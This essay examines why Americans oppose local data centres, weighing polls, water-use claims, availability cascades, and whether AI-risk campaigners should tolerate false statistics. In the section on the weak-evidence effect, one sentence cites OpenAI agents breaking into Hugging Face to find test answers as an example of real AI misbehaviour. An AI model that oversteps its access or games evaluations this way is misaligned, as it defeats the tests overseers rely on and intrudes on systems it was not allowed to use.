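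He also argues that if people opposed data centres to punish technology companies, they would dislike the companies as much as the buildings. In the polls he cites, even Facebook has a net approval of +13 points, while data centres are at −60. Amazon's warehouses are popular too, although blocking one would hurt Amazon more directly than blocking a data centre would. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports a similar result from a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), online-shopping warehouses scored 0.61 and data centres 0.51.

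People can like a company they use and still distrust the industry. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), 52% of voters said Big Tech was a greater threat to the country's future than big government. Masley argues that almost any industry polls badly with "big" in front of its name.

### How quickly opinion changed

In August 2025, Heatmap found that 44% of registered voters were in favour of having a data centre built near them and about 42% were against. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) notes that water and electricity use were the most persuasive arguments against in that poll. By late May 2026, 21% were in favour and 71% against. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports 75% opposition in Heatmap's next poll, in mid-August.

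Gallup, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center and Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI companies, have also asked similar questions. Their results appear in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Gallup), *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg, 2026) and *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (Axios).

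| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | People asked | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2–18 March | US adults | 27% | 71% |
| Milltown Partners | 10–20 May | 6,872 registered voters | 38% | 34% |
| Heatmap | Late May | 4,118 registered voters | 21% | 71% |
| Fox News | 12–15 June | 1,002 registered voters | 32% | 67% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | 14% | 61% |

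Milltown and Heatmap polled in the same month, yet Heatmap found twice as much opposition. More of Milltown's respondents took neither side, 28% compared with 8% of Heatmap's. But among those who took a side, 47% were against in Milltown's poll and 77% in Heatmap's, so the neutral respondents explain only part of the gap.

Changes in one pollster's results over time are more informative, because the question usually stays the same. In Annenberg's polls, opposition rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. btw.media reports that in polls by Public First for POLITICO, opposition to a data centre within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 41% in July.

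Opinions of AI hardly changed in the same period. The share of people who expected AI's effect on the country to be negative was 42% in Annenberg's spring survey and 39% in the summer, a difference small enough to be chance. This seems to count against the idea that data centres are a stand-in for AI, but voters may have disliked AI all along and only recently found something nearby to object to. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that in early 2025 most voters had heard little or nothing about data centres being built in their communities.

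A better test is whether people who like AI object less to data centres, and here the surveys disagree. Annenberg found that heavy users of AI were much less gloomy about it than people who never used it, but 60% of heavy users still opposed a local data centre, compared with 64% of non-users. In the Fox News poll, 54% of people who used AI at least weekly favoured one, as did 68% of those who called AI innovative or helpful. Only about 140 people were in that last group, so its figure could easily be off by eight points, but the gap is too large to be only chance.

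Opinion of data centres has also worsened on nearly every issue at once. The Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) compared answers from January with a survey of 10,548 adults in July and August. The share who thought data centres were "mostly bad" for the environment rose from 39% to 54%, and for home energy costs from 38% to 50%. Even for local tax revenue, which data centres often increase, it rose from 12% to 21%. These ratings could all have worsened together because of a general dislike of data centres, as Porter and Romero would expect, or because of a year of bad publicity, as Masley would expect.

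### The reasons people give

In April 2026 Gallup asked opponents to explain their view in their own words. Half mentioned resource use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Gallup also grouped 14% as having negative views of AI and 13% as having specific concerns about it, such as misuse or privacy. Masley couldn't tell how far these two groups overlapped, so he calculates that between 14% and 27% mentioned AI.

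His range leaves out a third group. Zeale's *Gallup finds most Americans oppose building AI data centers near them* lists another 12% who worried about jobs or about AI replacing workers. If nobody was in more than one group, 39% of opponents mentioned AI or jobs. Some of the 12% may only have meant that data centres create few jobs, so the share who mentioned AI is probably lower. Still, more opponents may have mentioned AI than water.

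The number of people who worry about water depends heavily on how the pollster asks. In July, ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) asked 2,202 registered voters how concerned they were about each item on a list of possible effects. Heavy water use concerned 74% of them, four times the share of opponents who brought it up with Gallup. But every item on the list, including noise, scored between 73% and 77%. The result shows that people will agree with almost any worry about data centres that a pollster suggests, so it isn't evidence that water matters especially to them.

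Another Fox News poll, in July, asked voters for their "primary reason" for opposing data centres. Masley concludes from the answers that voters are mostly worried about the buildings' immediate effects, not about AI more broadly. But the poll counts only one reason per voter, so if someone objects to a data centre slightly more because of water than because of AI, it counts only water.

Most opponents of data centres seem to have several reasons. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked more than 3,200 adults whether five factors had influenced their opinion of data centres: quality of life, the local economy, the environment, local resources and the development of AI. Nearly 80% of opponents said all five had. When opponents explained their views in their own words, "water" was one of the words they used most.

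Someone who still opposes a data centre after learning that it will use no water may have four other reasons, so their continued opposition doesn't prove that the water worry was a pretext. But giving water as a reason doesn't show that it is the main one.

### Two misleading numbers

Milltown Partners found that only 8% of opponents know of a data centre near their home. Axios took this as evidence that data centres have become a stand-in for anger about AI. The headline on Bove's article says that only 8% of opponents "actually live near one", but the 8% are those who know of one nearby. Bove also cites a Pew estimate that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data centre, so many people probably have one nearby without knowing it.

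Bove gives 8% as the figure for all Americans too. If that is right, opponents are as likely as anyone else to know of a data centre near home, and we can learn almost nothing about their motives from the number. People can also worry about water in a town where they don't live, or about a data centre that doesn't exist yet.

Masley also used a misleading number, one that favoured data centres, and retracted it after a reader pointed out that it meant something else. He had cited a survey in which support for data centres seemed to jump by 31 points when voters learned that the buildings could reuse the same water for ten years. The survey was apparently Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), which asked 1,010 registered voters in May whether this information changed their view. Of these, 37% said it made them more supportive and 6% said less, a difference of 31 points. That difference doesn't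 measure a rise in the share of supporters, because the 37% could all have been supporters already or have moved only from strong to mild opposition.

Rainey also tested other messages. The promise of a better local electricity grid scored 33 on the same measure, and a description of community benefits scored 28. Voters responded about as well to these messages as to good news about water, so even the correct reading of the survey doesn't show that water was their main concern.

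### An experiment that could settle it

Suppose a tenant keeps complaining to his landlord about the bins. He may well believe the bins are the problem, but neither he nor the landlord can be sure until somebody empties them. If he then stops complaining, the bins were the problem. If he starts complaining about a light he has never mentioned, he may just dislike the landlord, though the light may really be broken.

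Stated reasons have the same limits. They show what people believe and are willing to say, but not what would change their minds. Statistics can help a little. In the survey that the Salata Institute describes, people who thought a data centre would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support it than people who thought it would raise them. About half of that gap disappeared once the analysis controlled for their other beliefs, and the expected effect on quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as anything else. But people may expect a project to spoil their town because they already dislike it.

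An experiment avoids this problem by changing one thing at a time, and researchers have run partial versions of one. In April 2026, Change Research told some voters that data centres power technologies such as AI, and told others only that data centres store and process data. Local opposition was about the same in both groups. That counts against the stand-in view, unless most voters already assume that new data centres are for AI.

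Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, told 2,247 registered voters that a data centre in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water in a month. A random third also learned that this would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses. The comparison made little difference to their support. But 17 swimming pools may still sound like a lot, and nobody told these voters that the town could spare the water.

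A better experiment would vary both a data centre's water use and its purpose. Researchers would first ask people to explain their view of data centres in their own words. Two weeks later, each person would read about one of four proposed data centres, chosen at random. All four would have the same size, noise, taxes and electricity use. Two would take drinking water from the town every summer, and two would take none, under a contract that the water utility could enforce. In each pair, one would run AI and the other would handle bank payments and hospital records.

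The invented figures below show how many of the people who had named water in the first survey would support each proposal, depending on what they really objected to:

| Proposed data centre | They object to the water | They object to AI | They think AI isn't worth the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, uses town water | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| AI, uses no town water | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Banks and hospitals, uses town water | 25% | 50% | 50% |
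| Banks and hospitals, uses no town water | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The real results should look most like the first column of percentages if Masley is right, and more like the second if Porter and Romero are right. The third column describes people who accept both AI and water use but object to using water for AI. Real opponents are probably a mixture, and the experiment could show which view is most common.

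With differences this large, about 400 people who had named water would be plenty. To find that many, the researchers would need to survey a little over 3,000 people, if about 70% oppose a local data centre and 18% of opponents mention water, as in Gallup's surveys.

The researchers should also ask whether people believed the description, since voters who don't trust the contract will answer as if the water were still at risk. They should then ask for reasons again. People who repeat a reason they gave earlier probably had several concerns from the start. If many, like the tenant with the light, switch to a reason they had never given, that would be better evidence that water was a stand-in.

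### How a claim gains belief by repetition

People can sincerely believe a claim about water that hardly anyone has checked. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein explained how a claim can seem more plausible simply because more people repeat it. They called this an availability cascade, after the tendency to judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind.

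Suppose Ann reads an article saying that a data centre will dry out her town's wells, and tells Ben. Ben knows nothing about the subject, so he believes her. Carla works at the waterworks and has doubts, but after hearing the claim from both of them, she assumes they know something she doesn't. Dev is sure the claim is wrong but keeps quiet to avoid looking like a friend of the developer. A newcomer hears only agreement, though all of it comes from the one article Ann read.

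Kuran and Sunstein distinguished two processes, which often work together. Ben and Carla are in an informational cascade, in which people treat other people's beliefs as evidence. Dev's silence is part of a reputational cascade, in which people say what will keep them in good standing. Activists, companies and politicians can start either kind of cascade on purpose by publicising a vivid example.

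Both processes could plausibly affect what people believe about water. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports that most Americans feel they don't know a lot about data centres, so they have to rely on what others say. Romero's point about moral safety fits the reputational process, since it is safe to object to wasted water but awkward to question the objection. Masley thinks that after years of negative coverage, saying data centres are fine "seems almost like a conspiracy theory".

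But a true claim can spread in the same way, so a cascade isn't evidence that a belief is false. A surge in attention isn't evidence of a cascade either, because developers were proposing many more data centres.

The bottle-of-water claim shows how a statement can change as people repeat it. The Washington Post's headline was "A bottle of water per email: the hidden environmental costs of using AI chatbots". It left out the model, the email's length of 100 words, and the fact that most of the water might evaporate at a power station. When people retold the story, they replaced the email with any prompt, which made the figure 10 to 50 times Shaolei Ren's earlier estimate for GPT-3. Someone who saw the earlier estimate, the headline and the retold version might have thought that three sources agreed, although Ren's group had worked on both the earlier estimate and the one behind the headline.

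Masley has traced an older claim, about carbon, in more detail. In 2019 Hao reported that training one AI model could produce as much carbon as five cars from manufacture to scrapyard. The figure came from researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and was about 90 times too high, partly because they assumed Google had tested thousands of candidate models at full size, when it had used small versions that needed little computing power. One of the most cited papers on the ethics of AI repeated the number in 2021, and other writers then relied on it. By the time ChatGPT appeared in 2022, many educated people already thought of AI as unusually wasteful. Masley adds that researchers often cite the paper that corrected the figure, but the press barely covered it.

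### When a few drops are too many

Some critics know that a prompt uses only a few drops of water and still object, because they think AI isn't worth even that. Defenders of AI often call this hypocritical. By Masley's figures, making a pair of jeans takes as much water as 5.4 million prompts, so a critic who buys jeans seems inconsistent in objecting to the water used by a prompt.

Boyd (2026), in *AI and the Water Wasting Machine*, replies that you can object to a neighbour's running tap even if you have just bought jeans, because the jeans are useful and the running tap isn't. Golf is a harder comparison, because it uses a lot of water and is arguably frivolous. Boyd answers that golf may be wasteful too, and that if only people who never wasted anything could criticise waste, nobody could. Hypocrites may lose the standing to complain, but their hypocrisy doesn't make what they are complaining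 about acceptable.

That is a good defence against the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't show that the waste matters much. A town would have far more reason to switch off Boyd's Water Waster 3000, a machine that spins a useless wheel, if the machine used a thousand gallons a day than if it used one. Boyd suggests judging AI by its value per millilitre of water. At 0.9 millilitres a prompt, including the water used by power stations, a glass of water covers about 280 prompts, so someone who objects to AI on these grounds has to say that those 280 answers are together worth less than the glass of water.

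The water a data centre uses could be wasted if the AI's answers are useless or harmful. But a critic who thinks AI will destroy jobs or endanger people would object just as much to a data centre that used no water, so the water adds almost nothing to the case. It would be clearer to argue directly that AI isn't worth having.

Some factual corrections affect this objection more than others. A lower estimate of water use per prompt makes the waste less serious, but doesn't show that the water is well used. Comparing data centres' water use with that of golf courses won't persuade a critic who dislikes golf. Dry cooling removes the objection to water use at the sites that adopt it, but the critic can make the same objection to their electricity use.

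What a data centre uses the water for is more relevant. AI made up only about a quarter of data centres' work in 2025, so much of the water served purposes that critics of AI may well value. Many people also distinguish between uses of AI. In Annenberg's survey, 57% expected AI to have a good effect on medical research and 16% a bad one, while more people expected harm than good in each of the other 12 areas. Someone who objects to using water for a chatbot's jokes might accept its use in developing a new drug, even if it took more water.

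Someone who accepts that AI is useful can still ask who benefits. The town supplies the water, while most of the users live elsewhere and the profits go to the company. Bove reports that 59% of the voters in Milltown's poll objected that the gains from AI would go mainly to companies. Correcting the water-use figures doesn't answer that objection, but a better deal for the town might.

University of Virginia researchers asked people who didn't support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate for every resident would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, which suggests that many object to the terms and could accept a data centre on better ones. But 22% wanted more than $1 million, and some said no amount would be enough.

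## What inaccurate arguments do to trust and attention

Some people who worry about advanced AI know that the popular water figures are wrong but could gain from them, because anger about water may make the public warier of AI. They can correct the figures, keep quiet or repeat them. Which is best depends partly on how listeners react to weak or false claims. Researchers have studied this using claims about elections, tornadoes and icy roads.

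Karen Hao made an honest mistake when she published a figure that was a thousand times too high, and she corrected it once she knew. A physics teacher who leaves out friction is simplifying, and tells the class so. Someone who has seen Google's measurements and still tells an audience that every prompt uses a bottle of water is lying. Some people are between honest error and lying, such as a campaigner who suspects a figure is wrong and decides not to look it up. The audience can't always tell a mistake from a lie, because the wording can be identical. How the speaker responds to a correction is better evidence than the wording.

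### Why some people would let it pass

Suppose a campaigner believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and that good laws, passed soon, could halve it. Careful arguments may persuade people too slowly, while a shocking figure about water might get them to a meeting that night. If the figure makes those laws even slightly more likely to pass soon, refusing to use it on principle looks self-indulgent. Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Climate Change Activism* describes similar reasoning about the climate, in which a utilitarian would consider it right to scare the public into action if that did the most good overall.

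Campaigns also depend on allies who care about different things. A group that wants limits on AI may need the votes of people who are worried about their wells. Correcting those people's leaflets in public is unlikely to win their support, and it gives the data-centre developer something to quote.

Campaigners' opponents distort the facts too. Suppose a data centre's real effect on a town is 10 on some scale, the developer says it is 2, and residents believe the midpoint of the two sides' claims. If the campaigner says 10, residents will believe 6, but if the campaigner says 18, they will believe the true figure of 10. Exaggerating works only if the campaigner knows the true figure and residents don't expect exaggeration. Once residents expect it, they will discount what honest campaigners say as well.

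One of Masley's readers admires his honesty but found it hard to argue that public debate rewards honesty, since people make things up about effective altruists anyway.

### Masley's case for accuracy

In his 2026 reply, Masley says that no AI safety group he knows of promotes the false water claims, and that nobody senior has asked him to stop correcting them, so he is arguing against something people may be tempted to do more than something they already do.

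Masley compares the present with the 1930s. Someone who heard about the discovery of the neutron and worked out that nuclear weapons were possible could not have known how governments would behave once they had them. He thinks that person's best hope was an open debate in which people could notice their own mistakes. If one side had used tricks to win supporters, others would have used tricks to win them back, and people would have been too committed to their side to adjust when the danger came.

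He also expects a movement that recruits with bad statistics to attract people who don't check them. This worries him because dealing with advanced AI means making hard judgements with little evidence. He wouldn't turn away people who used to believe the water claims, since everyone has believed something false at some point.

Warnings about advanced AI already sound like science fiction, so listeners need some other reason to trust the people who give them. Masley started worrying about AI in 2016 and faced a lot of scorn for it. In 2025 he heard a panellist ask whether effective altruism was "just hopping on the AI bandwagon", which he calls the most painful sentence he heard that year. If the people who warn about superintelligence also repeated false claims about water, a sensible listener might attribute both to a general dislike of AI.

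The argument about debate is sound, but a single lie might still help the person who tells it. If everyone lies, public debate becomes useless to everyone, but one campaigner's lie does only a little of that damage, and the campaigner's own cause gets the benefit. A farmer who puts one more cow on a shared pasture is in the same position. A movement therefore has good reason to want a rule against lying. The points about allies and discredited warnings do imply that lies will backfire, but Masley's evidence for them is mostly his own experience. He calls these opinions "not-super-confident" and admits that he may want his work on data centres to fit with his fears about AI.

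One of Masley's reasons doesn't depend on any prediction. He thinks people who join a cause because of a false statistic haven't really agreed with the cause, and he would rather treat them as intelligent friends who are wrong about one thing.

### Schneider's double bind

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the same temptation in a 1989 interview with the magazine *Discover*. He said that scientists have a duty to include all their doubts, but they are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of a disaster. To do that they need public support, and so press coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements," he said, and say little about any doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to decide how to balance being effective with being honest, he said, adding, "I hope that means being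 both."

Critics have quoted the middle of that passage ever since. *Quote-mining Stephen Schneider* (Hudson, 2016) gives the longer version and describes how opponents cut it. In a 1996 reply published by the American Physical Society, Schneider complained that people with vested interests kept using partial quotations to claim he favoured exaggerating threats.

Schneider's conclusion makes clear that he wasn't recommending dishonesty, but the passage treats simplifying and leaving out doubts as the same thing. Scientists have to simplify, and the geologist Iain Stewart, on the website Paleoseismicity, defends Schneider for describing global warming in ways that weren't strictly correct but got the essence across. Leaving out doubts is harder to defend, because people need to know about them to decide how much a precaution is worth. A listener who hears "will" when the scientist means "might"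 will greatly overestimate the probability of the danger.

The quotation's later history gives some support to both sides of the argument about lying. Schneider said openly that he hoped to be honest, and it didn't protect him. But his critics evidently thought that a scientist who seemed willing to exaggerate helped their side, and they were still using his words decades later.

### When a weak argument is worse than none

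In theory, weak evidence should raise belief a little. NHPR's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* (2013), by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, gives the example of two bags of 100 sweets, one with 45 caramels and the other with 55. If you pick a bag at random and draw a caramel from it, the chance that you have the second bag rises from 50% to 55%.

Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman found in 2011 that people often react the other way. In one of their questions, described by Brown University (2011), people judged how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Those who first read that a bill offered buyers a $250 tax credit thought this outcome less likely than those who read nothing about a credit, although a separate group agreed that the credit was evidence in favour.

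The researchers found the same with a real election. Before the 2010 midterms, they asked people how likely the Republicans were to win the House of Representatives. People who first learned that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate in a close race rated the likelihood at 56.3 out of 100 on average, compared with 64.8 for those who weren't told. In two of the five experiments, people could take a certain $10 or gamble on getting $30 if the predicted outcome happened. Those who had seen weak supporting evidence were less willing to gamble.

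Fernbach's team thinks people concentrate on the cause they have just heard about and forget the others. Someone who hears about a $250 credit asks whether $250 would change many minds, while someone who hears nothing thinks of fuel prices and better batteries. Another explanation is that listeners expect a speaker to use the best argument available, so they take a weak one as a sign that there is nothing better, as they would if a job reference praised only the candidate's taste in ties. The LessWrong post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* reproduces a summary in which the researchers say their second experiment ruled this explanation out, but several readers of the post were not convinced.

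Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, tested the second explanation with a game. 723 people acted as judges and had to decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, was above 5 inches. Two contestants could see the sticks, and each could show the judge one. One contestant earned a reward if the judge decided the average was above 5 inches, and the other if the judge decided it was below.

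Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" shows a 6-inch stick, and all the lengths are whole numbers. If the contestant picked that stick at random, the other four should average about 5 inches, and all five about 5.2. But if the contestant picked the longest of the five, the others are between 1 and 6 inches and average about 3.5. All five then average about 4, so the stick is evidence for the other side.

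Participants reasoned much like this. Before judging, they predicted which stick a contestant would show. Among the 67% who expected the strongest one, a weak stick lowered belief in the contestant's side to 34.7, on a scale where 50 was neutral. Among the rest, belief stayed at 50.1. The game doesn't rule out that people sometimes forget other causes, so both explanations could be right. But the results are good evidence that a weak argument does most harm when listeners think it is the speaker's best.

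With AI, such a backfire would mainly affect people who can see that the water argument is weak. An engineer or a legislator's adviser who knows that a prompt uses a few drops might hear the bottle claim and conclude that critics of AI have nothing better. People who believe the claim think it is a strong argument, so the experiments give no reason to expect it to backfire with them. Researchers also used true evidence in the experiments and measured its effect on the outcome it supported. They did not test whether a bad argument about water makes people less worried about superintelligence.

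The paperclip story carries a similar risk if a newcomer takes it as the best evidence for the danger. A speaker can reduce the risk by starting with what real systems have done, such as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers. According to Sloman, drawing attention to an opponent's weakest argument is a good way to undermine their whole position. An AI company that wanted to make its critics look foolish could therefore keep talking about bottles of water.

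### Tornado warnings and icy roads

If false alarms make people ignore later warnings, they can kill people. The economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter looked for this effect in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), using American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They compared areas where different shares of past warnings had been false, while allowing for other differences between tornadoes. Where the false-alarm share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average.)

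Warning people less often reduces false alarms, but forecasters then miss more storms or give shorter notice. Simmons and Sutter estimated that these two effects roughly cancel out, so changing how often forecasters warn would not save lives by itself. Forecasters would have to get better at telling which storms were dangerous. They did later raise their threshold for a warning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, and Simmons saw some merit in the change.

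Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the southeastern United States and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, so many of them may not have noticed the false alarms. The survey relied on what people said they did, and Simmons and Sutter, who counted deaths, couldn't see who had ignored a warning. False alarms probably do some harm, but nobody can say with confidence how much.

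A laboratory experiment avoids some of these problems. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) gives the details. Salting cost $1,000 of play money and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of frost was above 20%. Most of the 354 students received advice from a computer, and the researchers varied how cautious that advice was.

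Even good advice produced many false alarms. When the computer used the 20% threshold, 29 of its 45 recommendations to salt, or 64%, came before nights that stayed above freezing. A more cautious setting raised this to 38 of 56, or 68%. The nine extra false alarms made students less likely to follow the advice. The students also trusted the forecasts less and made worse decisions. The effect was moderate, and reducing false alarms slightly below 64% made no significant difference. Telling students the probability of frost helped more than reducing false alarms did.

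*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, which reports a similar game about warning sirens, also found that people were more likely to act on a probability than on a flat recommendation. They stopped believing the recommendation more easily because it was falsely certain. Giving people both worked nearly as well as could be hoped, but explaining how the forecaster had used the risk figures was no substitute for giving them.

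In these games, at least, admitting doubt made the warning more effective, so Schneider's bind did not apply. That is encouraging for people who warn about AI, but the students' probabilities were based on weather records, and the students could see whether the forecasts came true. Nobody has such records for superintelligence. A percentage for the chance of extinction may also seem more precise than it is.

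Loss of trust can make a big difference to whether a doubtful warning is worth giving. If false alarms do no lasting harm, a remedy that costs 1 and prevents half of a possible loss of 100 is worthwhile when the danger has a probability above 2%. Now suppose that each false alarm also does damage worth 10, because people pay less attention next time. If p is the probability of the danger, the remedy is worthwhile when:

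p × 50 > 1 + (1 − p) × 10

That requires p to be above about 18%. The smoke-detector principle still holds in that it can be right to act on a warning that is probably wrong, but much less often than if false alarms didn't reduce trust.

Tornado warnings differ from warnings about AI in two ways. A tornado warning expires within hours, so everyone can see whether it was false. A warning that AI might one day cause a catastrophe has no such deadline, though a claim that a data centre will dry out the town next summer does. Tornado warnings also come from a single weather service, while claims about AI come from many people who often disagree. The water claims would damage trust in AI safety researchers only if the public thought the researchers and the people making those claims were the same. Masley's experience with the panellist suggests that some people do think so.

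### What a correction changes

If voters punish politicians for false claims, campaigners have a practical reason to avoid making them. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, tested whether voters do this during the 2016 US presidential election. Donald Trump had suggested in his convention speech that crime was soaring. In the first experiment, a control group read about birdwatching and four other groups read different versions of a news article about the speech. One version had no correction, and three included FBI figures showing a long fall in crime. In two of those three, Trump's campaign chairman dismissed the figures, and in one of these he also accused the FBI of political bias. The second experiment corrected a claim about lost jobs on the night of a presidential debate.

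The corrections made people's beliefs about crime and unemployment more accurate, even among Trump's supporters and even when his chairman rejected the figures. They had no measurable effect on what people thought of Trump.

Corrections also seem to have little effect on broader beliefs. In *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections*, Carey, Chun and colleagues (2024) studied false claims that fraud had decided Arizona's 2022 election for governor. They surveyed 2,896 Americans, half of whom read a fact-check and half an article about birdwatching. On a four-point scale, the fact-check took 0.27 points off belief that ballot problems had affected only conservative areas. It took 0.06 points off belief that the winner had won by fraud, perhaps because more than half of the birdwatching group already strongly rejected that claim. People who read the fact-check were no more confident in American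 elections generally, and thought fraud was just as common.

Carey and colleagues cite an exception, an experiment by Thorson and Abdelaaty in which correcting mistakes about the content of refugee policy increased support for refugees. That correction concerned the policy itself, so it may have been more relevant to people's general view than a correction about one disputed county is to their view of a whole country's elections.

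If people treat water the same way, many will accept that a prompt uses only a few drops but still dislike data centres as much as before. Masley's corrections would then leave people better informed about water without changing many votes.

The results also offer limited reassurance to a campaigner who exaggerates. Trump's supporters accepted the correction and kept supporting him, but they already knew a great deal about him and had many other reasons to do so. A small group asking the public to take superintelligence seriously doesn't have that kind of loyalty. The corrections also showed only that a claim was wrong. Listeners might react more strongly to proof that the speaker knew it was wrong when making it, which neither experiment tested.

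### Does one worry crowd out another?

Masley fears that talk of water use distracts people from the dangers of advanced AI. Others have long complained that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

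Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines on one theme, either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. Participants in later studies also judged how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

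On a five-point scale, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third study could be due to chance. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

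The exception was in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 predictions, and three or four of those would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance even if no effect were real. Once they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed significance, and it did not appear in the third and largest study.

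This is good evidence that reading about one danger doesn't make people dismiss another, at least for a few minutes. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because a person can rate every danger 10 out of 10 without giving anything up, but legislators have a limited number of days to pass bills, and a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two projects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

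*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for that wider claim. Investment in AI and talk of extinction grew at about the same time, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both. The paper accepts that warnings could distract people if they were very abstract, concerned only future systems and played down present harms. The paperclip story on its own meets the first two conditions, but a speaker can easily tell it without playing down present harms.

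Hoes and Gilardi didn't test headlines about water, which might distract people in a different way. Masley kept meeting people who had never tried a chatbot because they had heard it was terrible for the environment, so they hadn't seen how quickly the systems were improving. He considers that improvement the easiest argument for taking the danger seriously. He also thinks it is hard to see a prompt as both a shameful waste and something powerful. An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's could test this by showing people headlines about water and then asking what they thought AI could do.

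Campaigners who think the truth about extinction doesn't hold people's attention don't need false claims about water, because they can choose a nearer worry with better evidence than the bottle of water. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) agree that warnings about extinction have failed to produce lasting campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They report that people become more concerned when they hear about dangers closer to home, such as those to jobs, relationships and mental health.

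Direct arguments about extinction can also change minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

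This evidence is modest because Soares gave the talk, the audience had chosen to come, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Still, newcomers took the argument seriously without first hearing about water. The experts' answers, however, raise the concern that an argument can be most persuasive to the people least able to check it.

### A building ban as an answer to AI

Masley's main political worry is that voters will count data-centre bans as action on AI. He imagines one candidate who wants strict rules for AI companies to prevent a catastrophe and another who wants to ban data centres, and he suspects that voters would see the second as tougher. A politician who has backed a ban can then claim to have dealt with AI, and anyone who proposes rules for the models has to explain why a second AI law is necessary. A ban would be a poor substitute for such rules, because one state's ban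 would probably delay AI by only a few hours.

He isn't sure about this, and accepts that the public might get both. Anger about data centres could also bring people to meetings where they hear about other dangers for the first time. At its best, he says, the backlash is a chance to invite many more people to think seriously about AI.

The evidence from 2026 is thin and fits either view. The summary of the Sanders bill cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI wipes us out, so the bill's sponsors are using the fight over buildings to publicise the larger danger. But a voter who reads that estimate next to a building ban may assume that the ban deals with the danger, as Masley fears. Although a national halt is popular with voters in both parties, Heatmap's poll doesn't show whether those voters would still want rules for AI models once a halt was in place.

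New York's moratorium, which began in July, offers an early test of Masley's worry that data-centre bans use up demand for other AI laws. If legislators there lose interest in regulating AI models while those in similar states press on, the worry will look stronger. The comparison will be rough, since a state that stops data centres probably already cares more about AI. A survey could give a clearer answer sooner. Researchers could remind a random half of voters in a state with a ban that their governor had halted new data centres, then ask everyone surveyed how much they wanted strict rules for the most advanced models. The difference in support between the two groups would show whether the ban was using up demand for other laws or helping to create it.
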